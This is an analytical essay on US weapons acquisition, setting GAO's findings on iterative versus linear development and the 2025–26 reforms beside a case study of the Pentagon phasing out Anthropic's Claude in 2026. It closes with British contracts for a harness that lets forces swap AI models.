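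Project records show that big projects usually miss their targets. The case for slow planning rests more on examples such as Pixar and Sydney, which don't establish that thorough planning makes building faster, because an easy project allows both. Slow planning also doesn't stop forecasts from going out of date, so a navy that spent ten years perfecting the design of a digital frigate could still build one that doesn't meet its needs.

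### What GAO found in successful companies

GAO found that leading companies review their business cases at least every six months. These reviews matter mainly because managers can act on them. They can drop a technology that is not ready, which GAO calls "off-ramping", and move money between products as the evidence changes. The companies test designs with users on physical prototypes and on digital twins, which are computer models that update with data from the real product. Of the 48 weapon programmes that GAO checked in 2026, four had or planned a full digital twin.

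The companies also stop redesigning the hardware once it meets users' needs for the first version, and leave later improvements to software. GAO and Flyvbjerg therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both want many inexpensive revisions and then a fixed design, and the Navy's frigate programme did neither. GAO then expects the company to sell a basic product and improve it, which suits a satellite or a drone. But a railway tunnel can't be used until it is finished, so for such projects Flyvbjerg recommends testing the most detailed model possible before building anything.

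A navy that gets a new frigate once in a few decades has good reason to ask for everything at once, whereas a company that expects to launch another version soon can leave a feature out of this one. The longer list of requirements makes the ship slower to develop, which delays the next chance to add anything. If this is right, slow development in one programme leads to slow development in the next, and linear development would be part of the cause. GAO's findings are consistent with this argument but do not measure the effect.

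The evidence from companies has a serious limit, because GAO chose 14 of them for their rankings, awards, reputation for innovation and record of financial success. This excluded companies that worked in the same way and went bankrupt, which is the bias that Denrell described. Companies also get quick feedback from sales, while an army may not learn how good its missile is until a war.

### The fast pathway that also stalled

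The department already has a quicker route, the "middle tier of acquisition", which it created after a 2015 law. It is for programmes that should deliver a prototype or start fielding a weapon within five years, and it skips the traditional requirements process. The headsets took this route and ran into trouble, as did other programmes.

GAO reported in July 2026 that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the pathway between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. It counts a technology as mature when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, which is level 7 on a nine-point scale. For satellites the threshold is level 6, because they are hard to test in space. Some programmes started at level 3 or 4. Of eight that remained on the pathway, seven still had immature technologies.

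The Army did not identify the critical technologies for its new infantry vehicle, the XM30, until seven years after it put the programme on the pathway. Another programme, which is fitting new engines to the B-52 bomber, now expects to provide a first capability 14 years after it began, longer than the average for ordinary major programmes.

By contrast, the F-15EX fighter programme started with mature technologies and reached full production within five years. GAO concludes that programmes should start with mature technologies and develop immature ones separately, and the department agreed. The advice is sensible, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of a programme's starting point. The F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, and it would probably have gone well on any pathway.

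The stalled programmes are weak evidence against iterative development, because many of them did not use it. Fourteen of the 23 programmes that GAO reviewed had no plan for a minimum viable product. Oakley described some that planned five years of rapid prototyping followed by five or more years of further development. That is still a linear process with its first half renamed, and the pathway had mainly changed the deadline and the paperwork.

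A fixed deadline can also reduce testing. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that the Air Force cut the number of test flights for a hypersonic cruise missile from seven to five, and that officials still saw "effectively zero margin left in the schedule". If one flight fails badly, the programme will probably not finish the remaining flights in time. In the two-design example, this is like fixing the delivery date and skipping the prototype.

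The team replacing the Stinger anti-aircraft missile told GAO that it has no minimum version to start with, because every function of a missile is critical. The objection has merit, but the Navy found a way to start smaller with a torpedo. It split the programme in two, improving the torpedo's lethality first while keeping the existing engine, and leaving the new engine for later. It now expects a first version by early 2031 instead of 2033. The Stinger team is keeping its options open by having two contractors develop competing missiles, and the Army plans to choose between them after an operational assessment in 2027. This has already been useful, because the programme found in its own checks that some technologies were less mature than the contractors had reported.

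### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

On 7 November 2025 the Secretary of Defense issued one memorandum calling for an overhaul of the acquisition system and another ordering the department to abolish its central process for setting weapon requirements. Under a strategy published the same month, the department would manage related weapons as portfolios instead of running each programme separately. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*, the services must appoint portfolio executives who can shift resources and adjust requirements as needs change.

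The defence authorisation act for 2026 put these executives into law. It gave them authority over plans and budgets, required them to use iterative cycles, and let them change or end the development of a weapon. If this works, it removes one of the strongest incentives for early commitment, because an executive who can move money from a failing missile to a better one no longer has to spend it quickly to avoid losing it. Groves could similarly move people at Los Alamos, and Intel's rule moved factory capacity. But Congress still approves money programme by programme, and would have to consent before the department could restructure the budget into portfolios.

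The strategy also replaces the "analysis of alternatives", the department's formal comparison of options. That analysis took place early and largely on paper, so losing it may do little harm if tests of real designs take its place. If nothing replaces it, sponsors will find it even easier to settle on their first idea.

In June 2026 GAO thought it was too soon for results. On 3 December 2026 it published a comparison of the services' reform plans with the practices of leading companies. The plans included some of these practices, such as getting advice from everyone affected by a portfolio manager's decisions, but fell short on iterative development and on letting the managers make trade-offs, the two changes that would do most to prevent lock-in. According to GAO, this was because the services hesitated to give the managers that much power and found it hard to join up the offices for requirements,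 funding and buying, which had always worked separately.

The second reason resembles a complementarity effect. A budget office that plans years ahead needs fixed requirements, which also suit a buying office that measures progress against a fixed baseline. Reforming only requirements, budgeting or buying makes it fit worse with the other two. *Durable Defense* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, puts more weight on incentives that reward continuity over experiment. Either could explain why earlier reforms left the linear process in place. To show path dependence in the strict sense, a historian would have to search the records back to the McNamara years and find that each new rule made the next rule of the same kind more attractive.

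Faster buying also has risks. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that after staff cuts, weapons reached troops with undocumented shortfalls in effectiveness and survivability. An organisation that fields weapons quickly but does not record their faults cannot learn much from each version.

It will be hard to tell whether the reforms work. Lawmakers have asked for a comparison of the old and reformed processes, including how long each step takes. But the new process will handle different weapons, with a different budget and perhaps during a war, and nobody has ever developed the same weapon both ways. GAO is also not a neutral judge, because it now grades the reforms by how closely they follow its own recommendations. In *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), Oakley described GAO's reports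 since 2022 as a "roadmap" for the department.

GAO's records could support a better test. In 2026, 16 of the 48 programmes it checked had or planned a minimum viable product that met its standard. Following these and the other 32 until their weapons reach users would show whether programmes that start small tend to deliver faster. It would not show that starting small causes faster delivery, because the programmes that choose to start small may be the ones whose users can manage with a basic version.

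## Replacing an AI model already built into military systems

Most of the troubled programmes in GAO's audits failed before many people depended on them. But US Defense Department staff were already using Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic, every day when the department had to remove it in 2026. The episode gives unusually direct evidence of what it takes to undo an integration choice.

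### The dispute and the order

Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons, saying that AI is not yet reliable enough, or for mass domestic surveillance, which it said violates fundamental rights. The Defense Department said that it must be free to use the software for all lawful purposes and that a supplier's restrictions could put troops at risk.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the same day that he was labelling the company a supply chain risk (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). The formal designation followed in March. The military had six months to phase out Anthropic's model, Claude, according to Fortune (2026).

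Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts have so far ruled differently on each. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding it reasonable and rejecting the claim of retaliation. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports both rulings. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one.

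### Where the military used Claude

Anthropic was the first AI company to get a model approved for the Pentagon's classified networks, in late 2024. Until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run there, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

The best-documented use of Claude is in Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting made by the software company Palantir. Many of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Elsewhere, staff used Claude to search large datasets, and developers used it to write software and build agents that sifted information. Sources told Reuters that the technology was still in use during the conflict with Iran, after the ban.

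Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, describes the model as similar to a chatbot. It sat on top of existing software and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. That would have made it easier to remove than a guidance system, for example.

The department does not seem to have planned to depend on one supplier. Ma (2026) reports that Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called the extent of the reliance a shocking discovery. But Michael also led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he was not a neutral source.

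### Why users found it hard to replace

Changing the model itself was easy, according to a source close to Palantir. The work was in everything people had built around it. A Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026) on 19 March described several obstacles to replacing it, based on interviews with Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors.

Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, and developers would lose the agents they had made. Replacement systems would also need new security approval. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, two to three times the length of the phase-out.

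Many users also thought Claude was the better product. One contractor said that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Before the ban, an official told Axios that rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)). By March, some staff were using Excel to do by hand what Claude had done.

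Users had also learned where Claude tended to go wrong. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. This risk does not appear in a contract, and it is greatest for the people who had used Claude most.

A Pentagon technologist said some staff were putting off replacing Claude because they were still creating workflows with it, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement. Waiting made sense for anyone who thought a settlement was likely. If rebuilding a system costs 100 and there is an even chance that the ban will end, waiting saves 50 on average, minus the cost of the delay. But people who wait do not improve the replacement, so it looks worse to everyone else.

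### The replacement

Within hours of the Pentagon blacklisting Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. Ten defence companies backed by the investor J2 Ventures were soon replacing Claude, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

The department itself took longer. On 17 March its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would need more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On 31 August the department added Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

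On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had switched months earlier. Michael said that its users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok far faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

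If these figures are right, the department missed its deadline by a few weeks but did most of the work in about half the shortest time Saunders estimated. Approvals may have gone faster because the order came from the top. Saunders may also have been thinking of replacing a whole system, whereas much of the software around Claude could stay.

The 90% figure is hard to interpret because Michael did not say whether it counted systems, users or tasks, and he had reason to present the change as a success. It also does not show whether people got back everything they had lost. One official told Vincent that they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which could not connect to an inbox or let users build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

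### Switching cost or path dependence

The first question in Sydow and colleagues' test is whether an organisation was unable to take a better alternative. The department left Claude within about seven months, so it was not locked in as a whole. A developer whose agents ran only on Claude had much less choice in March, as did an analyst who had to go back to Excel. It is also unclear whether a better alternative existed at the time, since many users preferred Claude for its answers, while Hegseth rejected it over its terms of use.

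The next part of the test is whether there was a self-reinforcing mechanism. Some of the cost of leaving Claude clearly grew with use, because each new workflow added to what would have to be rebuilt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting a second model approved costs 100 and rebuilding each workflow costs 2. Leaving then costs 120 with 10 workflows and 500 with 200.

The growing expense of replacing Claude in 200 existing workflows does not by itself make it the better choice for the next one. If a rival is already on the network, a developer can build the new workflow with it and leave the others alone. The feedback works only if something carries over from one workflow to the next, such as skill in writing prompts for Claude or a need for the workflows to work together. Both are plausible, and Kahn's account of what users learn supports the first. The reports cannot show that either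 influenced anybody's choice, because Claude was the only model available on the classified networks for most of this period.

The difficulty was therefore mostly a switching cost, though path dependence may have been starting to develop. As in Hossain and Morgan's platform experiments, the first option's head start did not last, but the military's users switched because they were ordered to.

Linear development explains little of this, because the department bought a commercial product already on sale rather than forecasting a need years ahead and building to it. Its approval process probably did contribute. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months at the Pentagon. In the two-design example, slow and expensive approval raises *t*, the cost of trying a second option, so a department with one approved model has little reason to pay for another until something goes wrong.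 Michael has since said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading model changes so often.

### How far one case goes

The Pentagon's move away from Claude shows roughly how long an exit takes when an organisation's leaders insist on it and several suppliers want the work. Few organisations can order all their contractors to report what they use and start winding it down, as the Pentagon did. The department left because of a political decision, so its exit is not evidence of how often organisations leave a technology after finding a better one.

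Claude had also been on classified networks for only about 15 months when the ban came. After ten years, the military would have had more workflows to rebuild and perhaps fewer people who remembered how they worked. A language model is easier to replace than an engine or a hull because it takes in text and returns text.

Nearly all the evidence comes from the press, often from unnamed sources. People who thought the ban was a mistake had a reason to stress the difficulty of replacing the model, and the official who had publicly defended the ban had a reason to play that difficulty down. Their accounts differ widely, and none of these reports gives the total cost or measures how much work the military lost. The case shows that an organisation can remove an AI model after its staff have come to rely on it, but it is weak evidence of how much the removal costs.

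### Building systems so that models can be exchanged

One remedy is to design the system from the start so that any suitable model can run in it. On 2 December 2026 the British government announced the first two winners of a scheme to support British AI companies (Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026)). The details are in Military Technologies' *First Sovereign AI procurement contracts go to Arondite and Doubleword* (2026), which an AI system drafted from the announcement.

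Arondite, a defence technology firm, gets £3.1 million for Sovereign Harness, a project meant to let the armed forces swap models from different suppliers without changing the underlying systems. This would make it easier to leave a supplier. Doubleword gets £2 million to provide open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on computers in the United Kingdom for 18 months. A government that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it even if the supplier changes its mind.

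The American experience suggests which costs a harness could reduce.

| Obstacle to replacing Claude | Does it grow with use? | Could a harness reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Installing another model | No | Hardly, as this was already easy |
| Security approval | Yes, with each system that needs it | Yes, if officials approve the harness once and then test each model against a fixed standard |
| Rebuilding workflows and agents | Yes | Partly, as each one still needs testing with the new model |
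| Users' knowledge of the model's errors | Yes, until they know it well | No |
| Weaker rival models | No | No, but it makes changing easier once they catch up |

A harness that just connects models would solve only the easiest part of the problem. The larger savings depend on how officials approve new models and on whether developers keep good tests for their workflows.

Exchangeable parts also cost something to design. In the two-design example, cutting the switching cost by 10 saves 5 on average, because the organisation changes design only half the time. Modularity saves more when changes are frequent, so it suits language models if the best one changes as often as Michael says.

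American weapon programmes have tried the same idea for years under the name "modular open systems", meaning separable parts that connect through widely available standards, so that competing firms can supply them. In a January 2025 report, GAO found that 14 of the 20 programmes it reviewed were using the approach to at least some extent. Others said the extra design work would cost too much or take too long. Most of the 20 had not covered all the key elements of planning for it. This fits the incentives GAO describes elsewhere, since the programme pays for the modular design now and the savings go to whoever replaces a part years later.

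A harness can also become hard to replace. Arondite is building its project on Cobalt, its existing platform, which the Royal Navy, 16 Air Assault Brigade and UK Commando Force already use. Three weeks before the contract, the Royal Navy had agreed a multi-million pound deal to deploy the firm's software across the Commando Force, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite* (2026). Under the government's scheme, the companies keep the intellectual property. Each system connected to the platform then adds a reason to connect the next one. This is a more plausible source of increasing returns than anything in the reports about Claude.

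The platform could then become as hard to replace as the standard railway gauge. The British government could reduce this risk by requiring Arondite to publish the specification for its connections, so that another firm could build a compatible harness. That would be easiest now, while few systems depend on the platform.
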